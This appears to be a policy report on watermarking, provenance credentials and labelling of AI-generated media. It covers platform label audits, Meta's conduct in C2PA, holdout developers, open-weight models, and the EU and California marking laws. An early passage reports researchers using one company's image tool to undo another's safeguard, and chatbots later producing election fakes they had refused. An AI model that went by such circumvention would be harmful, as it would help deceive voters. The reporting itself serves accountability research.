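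By October, ChatGPT consistently answered these image requests with cartoons. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirms that the company had started doing this for pictures of election interference, so that nobody would mistake them for evidence. Over the same period, Google's Gemini stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. The researchers could also use one company's product to get around another's refusal. When Runway's generator replaced the ballots in a scene of ballot tampering with ordinary mail, they asked Gemini to put the ballots back, and it did.

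Norden and Harris (2026) also concluded in *The Second AI Election* that people could easily get around the safeguards of six popular models. In October, senior Democrats in Congress accused technology companies of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). But none of these changes broke the accord, because it had already expired.

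Campaigns used synthetic media heavily. By early October, the political scientists Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, had found many ads that did not disclose their use of AI, which they blamed on a patchwork of state laws. Deck's final total was more than twice their figure, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. It is unclear whether the old accord would have covered many of them, because its definition required content to be deceptive, which a clearly labelled video might not be, and platforms were to take care to protect political expression.

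Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. His win is weak evidence about persuasion, because Republicans lost heavily across the country and the ads may have cost their targets some votes without changing the result. But if AI-made content had little effect in 2026, when there was far more of it and no accord, it is harder to credit the accord with the calm of 2024. The comparison is imperfect because by 2026 several developers had better marks for AI-made content and public detectors, and some governments had begun to require them.

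## Do members do what they agreed to do?

The elections accord was almost too vague to break, but a platform's labelling of AI-made pictures is easy to test. A journalist can make a picture with a company's tool, post it and see whether a label appears. Journalists ran three such tests in October 2025 and March 2026, before the EU's marking rules applied, so the results show what companies did voluntarily.

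### What the platforms said they would do

Whether a platform has defected depends on what it promised to label. In February 2024, Meta announced that it was building tools to find "AI generated" information in C2PA and IPTC metadata. IPTC reported that Meta planned to label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock as those companies started adding this information. When TikTok joined C2PA that year, it said it would begin labelling AI-generated content with Content Credentials, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers*.

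LinkedIn and TikTok said they would use credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest promised this only for images (The Washington Post, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). According to Adobe (2024), Google planned for Search to tell users when an image's credentials showed AI use, but for YouTube it was only exploring how to show credentials for camera footage.

These were public announcements that no partner could sue over. But other companies had some reason to rely on them, because a developer gains little from signing its pictures if no platform reads the signatures.

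### Three tests

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran the largest test. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

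The Washington Post's test, also in October, was much smaller. Its reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had a credential naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, in a description they had to click to open, and it read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

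One video is too few to estimate a success rate, but platforms usually process uploads in a standard way, so the removal of credentials in all eight cases is good evidence that stripping them was normal. Only TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use credentials to label AI video, so the missing labels are evidence of broken promises for those two alone.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

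| Platform | What it had planned | October 2025 | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Use credentials to label AI content | Did not label the Sora video | 67% |
| Pinterest | Use credentials to label AI images | Best in the audit, at 55% | 67% |
| YouTube | Explore showing credentials for camera footage | Labelled the Sora video, out of sight | About 50% |
| TikTok | Use credentials to label AI content | Labelled only its own tool's output | About a third |
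| Instagram | Label images from other companies' tools | Often missed Meta's own output | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google had become more consistent about attaching credentials. The simple average of the five March figures is 46%, compared with 33% of all posts in October. That comparison is rough because the files were different and Indicator may not have posted equally on each platform.

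The percentages also depend heavily on which files the testers chose. Indicator found that labeling failures varied systematically with the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform. Posting another hundred files of the same kind would probably have produced the same pattern. Both audits used only AI-made content, so they couldn't measure how often platforms put AI labels on real photographs.

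The group AI Forensics examined search results on TikTok and Instagram. About half the TikTok posts with AI imagery had a label, as did 23% of those on Instagram, though that was only 13 posts. These results include posts whose creators disclosed AI use themselves, which may be why TikTok did better here than in Indicator's audits.

Platforms do label a lot of content. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, people saw AI labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. But these figures include items that users declared themselves, and Meta gave no total for AI-made content, so the share it missed can't be calculated from them.

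### Where the labels got lost

Testers found failures at every step of automatic labelling from metadata. The generator has to attach the metadata, the file has to keep it until upload, and the platform has to read it and show a label.

The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a credential nor a visible watermark. Some files had a credential but lost it before they reached the platform. The Decoder found the credential intact in a Sora video saved with the download button, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. Someone who saved the video that way might not have known that the credential was gone.

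Many failures happened when the platform looked for the mark. LinkedIn and Pinterest both labelled 67% in March, but they missed different companies' content. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. Each platform could therefore read two of the three companies' marks, which fits a score of 67% if the three supplied similar numbers of files.

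Although Google and OpenAI both follow the C2PA standard, Pinterest has a problem with Google's files because the two companies use different versions of the standard, and Google's credentials contain more complex assertions that Pinterest's software doesn't analyse. Two companies can therefore follow the same standard and still produce files that a third can read only in part.

A platform that removes a picture's credential on upload can still label the picture if it reads the credential first. But if someone saves a labelled picture from LinkedIn and posts it on Pinterest, the new copy arrives without the credential. A suspicious viewer could then try the detector of the company whose AI made the picture, if it has one, though Indicator fooled five of the six company detectors it found in August 2026.

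Finally, a platform may read the mark but not show viewers a label. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's content authenticity work, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that from May 2026 the label for realistic AI content would appear directly below long videos and on top of short ones. YouTube would also add labels automatically when its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use, and creators would be unable to remove the label from a file whose credential marked it as fully AI-generated.

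### Meta's conduct as a member

Meta joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024. According to the Linux Foundation's announcement, *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024), Meta had already used Content Credentials to help label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Eighteen months later, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to the images and videos people made on its meta.ai site. IPTC explains that Meta put the standard IPTC term for AI-generated content in its images' ordinary metadata, where IPTC information usually goes, while OpenAI and Google put it inside the signed C2PA manifest. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check the ordinary metadata for the term, so they missed Meta's images. That metadata is also unsigned, so someone could add or delete the term without causing a cryptographic check to fail.

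Instagram, by contrast, seemed to read the ordinary field and ignore C2PA manifests, so it recognised some of Meta's images and overlooked most of those from Google and OpenAI. IPTC inferred this from Indicator's results. Meta has said that it uses C2PA to find ads made with other companies' AI tools, Social Media Today reported, so Instagram may read credentials in some parts of its system. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in the March audit. If Instagram had read the same credentials on ordinary posts, it should have labelled far more than 15 of its 105 images.

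Disclosure of AI use was also rare in ads on Meta. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reported on a study by Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. The software flagged about one in 11 of the ad files it examined from 509 brands, and only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use. Some flags were probably wrong. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary files, about 340 of the flags would be mistakes, which would still leave about 3,000 AI-made files with at most two disclosures.

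Meta did not break its agreement with C2PA by choosing a different field, because members don't have to attach credentials to anything. The IPTC field it chose also counts as metadata, which Meta had promised in 2024 to put on its own images along with invisible watermarks. Meta's record on reading metadata is harder to defend, because it had said it was building tools to read both standards, and two years later Instagram apparently read only one on ordinary posts.

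The Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, examined one case in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). In June 2025 a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The post received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta's staff nor its fact-checkers reviewed it.

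Meta told the Board that it could automatically label only still images. Video and audio got the standard "AI info" label only if the person posting disclosed the use of AI. The stronger "high risk" labels required a decision by Meta's policy staff. The Board pointed out that someone pretending to run a news outlet would not disclose the deception. It ruled that Meta should have added a high-risk label. It also recommended that Meta attach credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools make, and show credentials to users wherever they exist.

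Meta doesn't have to follow such recommendations, but it must respond to them. In May, Meta replied that it had partly implemented three of the seven and was exploring stronger credentials, detection tools and watermarks. It declined to create a separate set of rules for AI content. The Board's co-chair, Khaled Mansour, called partial implementation "not good enough" (Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*).

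Meta then put more pressure on users. On 2 December 2026 it announced that it would limit the reach on Facebook and Instagram of realistic AI content that creators had not labelled (Bell, 2026, *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*). The new rule covers realistic images as well as video and audio, which Meta already required people to disclose. Creators can restore a post's reach by labelling it or asking for a review. Meta will also stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts (Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

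This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, but it applies to Meta's users and doesn't make Meta attach credentials or read the ones its rivals attach. It also depends on Meta noticing unlabelled AI content, the task on which Instagram did worst in the audits.

### How the companies explain it

Meta can point to a real difficulty with labelling. In May 2024 a photographer used an AI tool in Photoshop to remove a speck of dust from a photo of an Istanbul street, and Instagram added a "Made with AI" label, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). Another photographer, Peter Yan, asked the head of Instagram why his picture of Mount Fuji had the same label. Meta had read a signal from another company's software, as planned, but the label misled viewers.

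By July, Meta had renamed the label "AI info" and acknowledged that labels based on such signals had not always matched people's expectations (PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024)). It later moved the label for pictures that people had only edited with AI into a menu.

That episode is a good reason for caution with edited photographs, but it doesn't explain why Instagram missed pictures that AI had made from scratch, because Meta's own rules distinguish between signals for "created" and "modified". *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of a report by The Verge, describes the problem continuing, with the label appearing on photos after people removed the background in the design program Canva, while AI-made images went unlabelled. If Meta had set its system to be too cautious or too strict, one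 kind of error should have become rarer as the other grew. Having both suggests that the system was misreading the signals or relying on poor ones.

The Oversight Board accepted that Meta's methods may be limited because not every AI tool attaches the metadata and users can easily remove it. These problems limit what any platform can do, but they don't explain Instagram's result in March, because other platforms found the credentials in files from the same tools.

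Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's October findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond to Indicator, though a Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption "will take time".

### Defection or something else

A label can be missing for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Penalties might work on a firm that broke its commitment, but if a firm's software can't read a rival's file, an engineer needs a copy of that file to fix the problem.

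| Explanation | Closest example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | Instagram apparently not reading credentials after Meta announced tools to do so | A specific promise, and records showing that the company knew it was falling short and chose not to act |
| Free-riding | LinkedIn using rivals' credentials for its labels, then removing them | The company benefits from others' marks but adds or preserves none itself |
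| Incompatible standards | Pinterest missing Google's credentials | The platform labels a picture in one format and misses the same picture in another |
| Low priority | Google and Meta missing their own tools' output | A cheap fix, a company that knows about the problem, and no fix |

Free-riding poorly describes what Meta did with images. A free-rider would have read its rivals' credentials while leaving them off its own output, but Instagram seems to have ignored most of those credentials. Meta's seat on the committee may still have helped its reputation somewhat. LinkedIn comes closer to free-riding, although it contributes to the system by building software that reads credentials and labels pictures for its users.

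Incompatible formats explain much of the pattern in March, including the identical scores of LinkedIn and Pinterest. They can't explain why Google and Meta missed content from their own generators in October. Each company controls both the generator and the platform, so the more likely causes are low priority or teams that didn't coordinate. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, said that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA but needed the will.

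A tester could distinguish incompatibility from the other explanations with little effort. The tester would save four copies of one AI-made picture: one without metadata, one with the term in the ordinary IPTC field, one with an OpenAI-style credential and one with a Google-style credential. They would upload all four from the same device, then download them to see what the platform removed. If the platform labels some formats and misses others, the problem is in how it reads them. The tester could then tell the company and repeat the test three months later. A company that hadn't known about the gap would probably have closed it by then.

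Indicator's two audits come close to the second half of that experiment. The companies had almost five months between the first report and the repeat. Four platforms labelled a larger share the second time, but Instagram did not. Meta had seen the October findings, so ignorance is unlikely to explain Instagram's result in March.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator the results showed that voluntary commitments by these companies "cannot be taken seriously". That is much easier to defend for Instagram than for LinkedIn. It is too sweeping for LinkedIn, which ignored the Post's credentialed video in October but labelled every Google and OpenAI file in March.

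Even for Instagram, outside tests can't show whether Meta decided against the work or just never did it. Labels may annoy creators or reduce views, and Meta would know if they did. Settling the question would require internal evidence: how many engineers worked on reading credentials, whether managers delayed a working version, and what the company's own experiments showed about labels and engagement. After the October audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI made a more modest request, that companies name the specific technical obstacles so others could help remove them.

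## What happens when some developers stay out?

Meta fell short as a member of C2PA's steering committee. Other companies have left the committee, never joined, or published models that anyone can run without adding marks. In the all-or-nothing game described earlier, one holdout is enough to make cooperation fail. Real companies are harder to sort into members and holdouts, because a company can mark its output without signing any agreement, or sign several and mark only part of its output.

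### X and xAI

Twitter helped start the Content Authenticity Initiative and, according to Parsons in *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee*, co-wrote its first technical white paper. It joined the C2PA steering committee in May 2021 (C2PA, 2021). Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and later renamed it X. When Meta joined the committee in September 2024, the Linux Foundation no longer listed X among the steering members. X is now a free member without a vote.

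X is still pursuing labels. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported in November that the platform was testing an automatic way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-made. If X relies on a forensic classifier, it can do this without its rivals' help.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which also generates images. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* and found that xAI's images carried only metadata. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared eight AI developers in *Indicator Watermarking* and listed no watermark for Grok's text or images. The two findings are compatible because the institute didn't count metadata as watermarking.

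In August 2026, xAI was the only major maker of language models that had not signed the EU transparency code, according to *ChatGPT might follow Claude's watermark pledge* (Koopman, 2026). Less than three months later, it announced that it would watermark text from Grok models for developers in every region from 7 November. The company said it was responding to the EU's AI Act, according to *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The watermark slightly shifts the model's choice of tokens in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Customers can turn it off, according to *Output Watermarking*, SpaceXSI's documentation for Grok's developer service.

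Mistral, a French developer, signed the code. Williams (2026) reports in *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* that the company marks output by default in its own app, Vibe, including output from other companies' models hosted there. But businesses that build on Mistral's models through its developer services get unmarked output unless they ask for marks. For those customers, the company that refused to sign has the stricter default for text. The effect of this difference depends on how many customers change the setting, and neither company has given a figure.

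Marking synthetic media has little to do with the worst harm involving Grok. In 2026 xAI faced a scandal over sexualised images of real people made with its tool, and it promised to improve. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found such material still on the platform. Without announcing it, X also gave users a setting to stop Grok from editing photos they upload, according to the news digest AInauten's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. The setting does not protect a woman whose photo someone else uploads.

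A watermark could help a person humiliated by a fake image prove which tool made it. But such images humiliate the people in them even when every viewer knows they are fake, so a label does not undo the harm. Preventing it depends on the developer refusing the request and the platform removing the image.

### Midjourney

Midjourney did not sign the elections accord. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, its images carried metadata identifying them as AI-generated, but no watermark or Content Credential. Platforms could read this metadata even though Midjourney had not joined a shared system, but metadata of this kind is unsigned and easy to lose. Six systems in the audit relied on metadata alone, including Midjourney's and xAI's.

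Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a census carried out with WITNESS in August 2026, looked for public detectors from 13 large providers, including Midjourney and Grok. Seven had none. Ten of the 13 were C2PA members, SynthID partners or signatories of the EU code; the exceptions were Midjourney, Grok and the music generator Suno. At least four of the seven providers without a detector must therefore have joined one of these marking efforts, so lacking a detector was common among participants as well as outsiders.

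### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed neither the White House commitments nor the elections accord, but they are subject to China's labelling rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, a national standard adopted in 2025 covers text, images, audio, video and virtual environments. For each, it sets where the label must appear, what information it must contain and how noticeable it must be. It specifies details such as the size of written labels, how long they stay on screen and the speed of spoken ones.

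Unlike C2PA's approach, a visible or audible label lets viewers recognise synthetic content directly, without a decoder or a platform's cooperation. It also leaves the developer less choice, since the state decides what the label looks like.

The institute credited the three Chinese companies with watermarking because the standard requires it, but the requirement does not establish how well their products comply. Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit included six apps from providers based in China, and none added a machine-readable mark or a visible label. But the audit dates from March 2025, too early to show what the standard changed. Repeating it would also show whether Chinese companies include the labels for users abroad.

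Chinese companies are not all outside the Western efforts, either. TikTok, which belongs to ByteDance, sits on the steering committee of C2PA.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. OpenAI can mark every ChatGPT picture because the model runs on its own servers, but an open-weight model may run on the user's computer. When a separate program does the marking after the model runs, pictures are marked only if the user's software includes that program. The developer can't check whether it does, and can't cut off a user who leaves it out.

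Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit shows how easily marks are lost when a model is used outside its developer's app. They made at least two images with each of 50 systems, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, and looked for metadata, credentials and known watermarks. They found marks in images from 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their images.

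| How people used the generator | Systems tested | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model developer's own service, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney | 10 | 8 |
| An app built on another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| A model or app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 |
| An app that didn't disclose its model | 15 | 3 |

The British company Stability AI watermarked images made in its own app, DreamStudio, but the researchers found no mark in images from three versions of its Stable Diffusion model run from their pages on Hugging Face. The researchers may have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed, so the true number of systems that add them could be somewhat higher. But all these systems ran online, and people who run a model at home probably add marks even less often.

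Few companies make the models behind these apps. Almost all the apps that named another company's model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore suggest that these developers build the watermark into the model itself, and Meta has worked on methods for doing this. The mark would then appear unless a user made an effort to avoid it, whereas today someone has to add it. This would catch many careless users but would not stop determined ones, because people can remove marks of any kind.

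### Which tools do harmful deepfakes come from?

If most harmful deepfakes came from tools that do not mark their output, marking by the big companies would do little to help people recognise them. There is no reliable estimate of how many come from such tools. The share is hard to measure because an unmarked file can rarely be traced to the tool that made it, so researchers have counted the tools instead.

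*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the largest count of AI models adapted to depict a particular real person. It found almost 35,000 on Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share models. Nearly all were on Civitai, and users had downloaded the models about 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and many were described as being for making sexual images, which both sites forbid.

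Most of the versions use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Training the add-on takes as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Hawkins and colleagues noticed that people began making these versions at a faster rate after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024.

These figures show that unmarked tools for making sexual deepfakes are plentiful and popular, but not what share of deepfakes those tools produce. One download may lead to no pictures or thousands. The researchers made no images, for ethical reasons, and could not count models that people share privately. The Grok scandal showed that a mainstream service can be a large source too.

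The figures are also weak evidence that watermarks drive people to other tools. Hawkins and colleagues point out that commercial services often filter out requests for sexual images of real people, while anyone can run an open model without a filter. People who wanted these images therefore had a good reason to use open models even without watermarking.

But the study shows how easily people can switch when a commercial service gets in their way. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as real could switch just as easily to avoid a mark. So far there has been little need, because platforms miss many marks and popular commercial tools still make convincing election fakes. If platforms get better at reading marks, the incentive to switch will grow, and a marking scheme that looks useful today because some deceivers don't bother to avoid it may catch a smaller share of them.

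### What partial coverage is good for

Rijsbosch and colleagues find it reassuring that the largest providers already mark their output, but they expect it to be extremely difficult to protect society from people with malicious intentions, especially as models become small enough to run at home. They also warn that once people are used to seeing marks on AI-made pictures, an unmarked fake may look more genuine than it would have before.

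Both views can be right about different pictures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newsroom checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 600 are real, 300 are harmless AI-made pictures such as jokes and illustrations, and 100 are AI-made pictures meant to deceive. Suppose also that 80% of the harmless AI-made pictures carry a readable mark but only 20% of the deceptive ones do, because people who want to deceive more often choose tools that don't add marks.

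| | Before the check | Pictures with no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 600 | 600 |
| AI-made, harmless | 300 | 60 |
| AI-made, deceptive | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 |

The check identifies 260 AI-made pictures, which saves the newsroom a lot of work. AI-made pictures are 40% of the whole pile but only 19% of the pictures without a mark. The share of deceptive pictures, however, is slightly higher among those without a mark, at 11% compared with 10% overall, so an editor would be wrong to treat them as safer. This happens whenever deceptive pictures carry marks less often than pictures in general do. Here, 20% of deceptive pictures carry marks, compared with 26% of all pictures.

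If half of the deceptive pictures had carried marks, their share would have fallen from 10% to 7%, and a clean result would have been mildly reassuring. So whether partial coverage helps against deception depends largely on how careless deceivers are, and nobody has good data on that. It clearly helps with ordinary AI-made content, which is most of what people see, when that content is made with mainstream tools.

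There is some evidence that marking synthetic media is already common. Google's watermark was on more than 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, according to Rijo. Eight of the ten developers that ran their own image generators in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit added some mark. But open models are also widely used. Hawkins and colleagues reported that the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion together had 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face alone, though many of those were probably by programmers and automated systems.

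Google tries to keep people from misreading clean results. Its public detector's website says the tool "is not a general AI detector". Google reports 1 million verification requests a day, according to Rijo, so the warning has to reach a lot of people. If even a small share of users take "Watermark not detected" to mean that a picture is real, the detector will regularly lend credibility to fakes made with other tools.

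### Does each new member make it easier for the next?

On the optimistic view, partial coverage also grows, because each company that joins makes joining cheaper or more useful for the rest. The SynthID partnerships fit this view, since Google's research lowered the cost for its partners. Each new partner also gives people more reason to check files and gives platforms more reason to build in the checks.

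It is harder to tell whether this process is drawing in companies that had stayed out. xAI said the AI Act led it to watermark text. Mistral's announcement was in the news on 3 December 2026, one day after Indicator's reported deadline for all providers in the EU to make their content detectable. Both companies may also have found the work easier because others had done it first, but the timing fits a legal deadline better than a gradual spread from one company to the next.

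Change has been fastest in text marking. In August 2026, Anthropic became the first major developer to announce a plan to mark text, Koopman reported. By the start of November, the commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IT之家, thought that ChatGPT in North America was the only major service still without an invisible text watermark. If he is right, OpenAI, a leading participant in image marking, was marking text where European law applied but not in North America, while xAI had chosen to mark it everywhere. His count can only cover services that companies run themselves, since nobody can see what people do with models on their own computers.

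Open-weight models are the least likely to change because of other companies' example. A new watermark in ChatGPT reaches every user with the next update, but a new watermark in an open model affects only the people who download the new version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading it more than 3 million times a month over two years later. It was one of the models in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark. Even if every developer marked the output of its future models, the older ones would keep producing unmarked pictures for as long as people used them.

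## What changed when marking became a legal duty?

xAI and Mistral both extended their marking within a month of a legal deadline. Two laws had begun to apply on 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act. Neither depends on a company having joined C2PA or signed a pledge, so companies that had stayed out of the voluntary schemes now had the same basic duty as those that founded them.

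### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 gives separate duties to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use them. A provider whose system generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the state of the art. A robust mark survives ordinary edits and attacks. Interoperable marking lets people check a file without knowing in advance whose mark it might carry.

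According to the European Commission, deployers must disclose deepfakes to the public, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the marking duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that leave the user's material substantially unchanged, or certain uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The tool that removed a speck of dust from the Istanbul street photo would probably have been exempt.

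An amending regulation gave providers four more months, until 2 December, for systems that were already on the EU market before 2 August. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, pointed out that the extension covered most of the chatbots and image generators people had used that summer, while models launched later had to mark their output from the first day.

On the same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to a general-purpose generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban addresses the harm in the Grok scandal much more directly than a marking rule does.

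A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower amount is the limit, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000.

For a large company, the maximum fine is a strong incentive to mark even if regulators rarely catch anyone. Suppose a company has a turnover of €10 billion and marking costs it €10 million a year. The maximum fine would be €300 million, so a one-in-thirty chance of paying it each year would cost the company as much, on average, as marking. But regulators can impose much smaller fines, and the incentive is weak for a company that expects a small fine or none.

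### The California AI Transparency Act

As first passed, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applied to companies whose generators were publicly accessible in the state and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026. As TechInformed explains, the Act's definition included text generators, but its duties covered only images, video and audio.

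A covered company had to provide a free public tool for checking whether its system had made or altered a file. The tool had to accept uploads and web links, and let other software send it files automatically. Every AI-generated image, video or audio file had to carry a hidden disclosure of the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The company could provide those details through a link to a permanent web page, which helps because a watermark holds little data. It also had to let users add a visible label.

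The Act also required a company that licensed its generator to someone else to make the licensee agree by contract to keep the hidden disclosure working. If the company learned that a licensee had disabled the disclosure, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence. This rule addressed a gap that Rijsbosch and colleagues had identified when they found no marks in most apps built on another company's model. But a company had to revoke a licence only if it knew about the change, and the licensing rule did not require it to check.

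The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with no detection tool would owe about $1.8 million after a year if a court treated this as one continuing violation, which is a small sum for a large developer. The Act does not specify whether each unmarked file is also a separate violation. If it is, the total could be enormous. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that a private person cannot.

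California changed the law within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, removed the million-user threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 also rewrote the duties on detection, provenance and licensing. An analysis written for the California State Assembly before the bill passed said it would rename the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool only reads marks.

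| | EU, Article 50 (providers) | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to mark | Any provider of a generative AI system on the EU market | At first, generators with over a million monthly users; since 30 September 2026, any that is publicly accessible in the state |
| Content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
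| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |
| Who enforces it | National authorities and the Commission | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels |

The two laws developed together. The academics who led the drafting of the EU's marking rules said California's law played an "instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate those rules. Their statement appears in a press release from the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California law (*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026), but the overlap is also clear in the texts of the two laws. A company that adds signed metadata and a hidden watermark to its pictures has done most of the marking that either law requires, so marking everywhere is cheaper than building separate products.

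### What signatories of the EU code promise

Article 50 sets goals, and the EU transparency code supplies methods for meeting them. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and civil society. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 50 applies whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will judge them individually. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) adds that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code.

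The code offers a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because only signatories get the simpler treatment. C2PA and the elections accord mostly offered members a better reputation, which a company could gain without marking anything. A company can't get legal certainty from the code without doing the marking, because the authorities can check whether it has done what it agreed to.

The code's wording is also firmer than the accord's. In the provider section, "will" introduces measures that signatories must carry out, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones. The required measures cover four areas.

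Signatories must put at least two layers of marking on images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. One is digitally signed, time-stamped metadata that records whether the content is AI-made, and the other is an invisible watermark. Fingerprinting is optional and not enough on its own. A company may replace the two layers with a single method if it can prove that method works at least as well.

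OpenAI was already putting both layers on its pictures before the code came out, so this measure made the leading companies' existing practice the expected minimum. A company like Midjourney would have to do far more to meet it, since its images carried only unsigned metadata when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a dispute about whether watermarking makes AI writing worse, since it slightly changes the model's choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed the cut-off with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The code acknowledges that marks in free-form text may be less reliable than those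 in very long text, and it lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.

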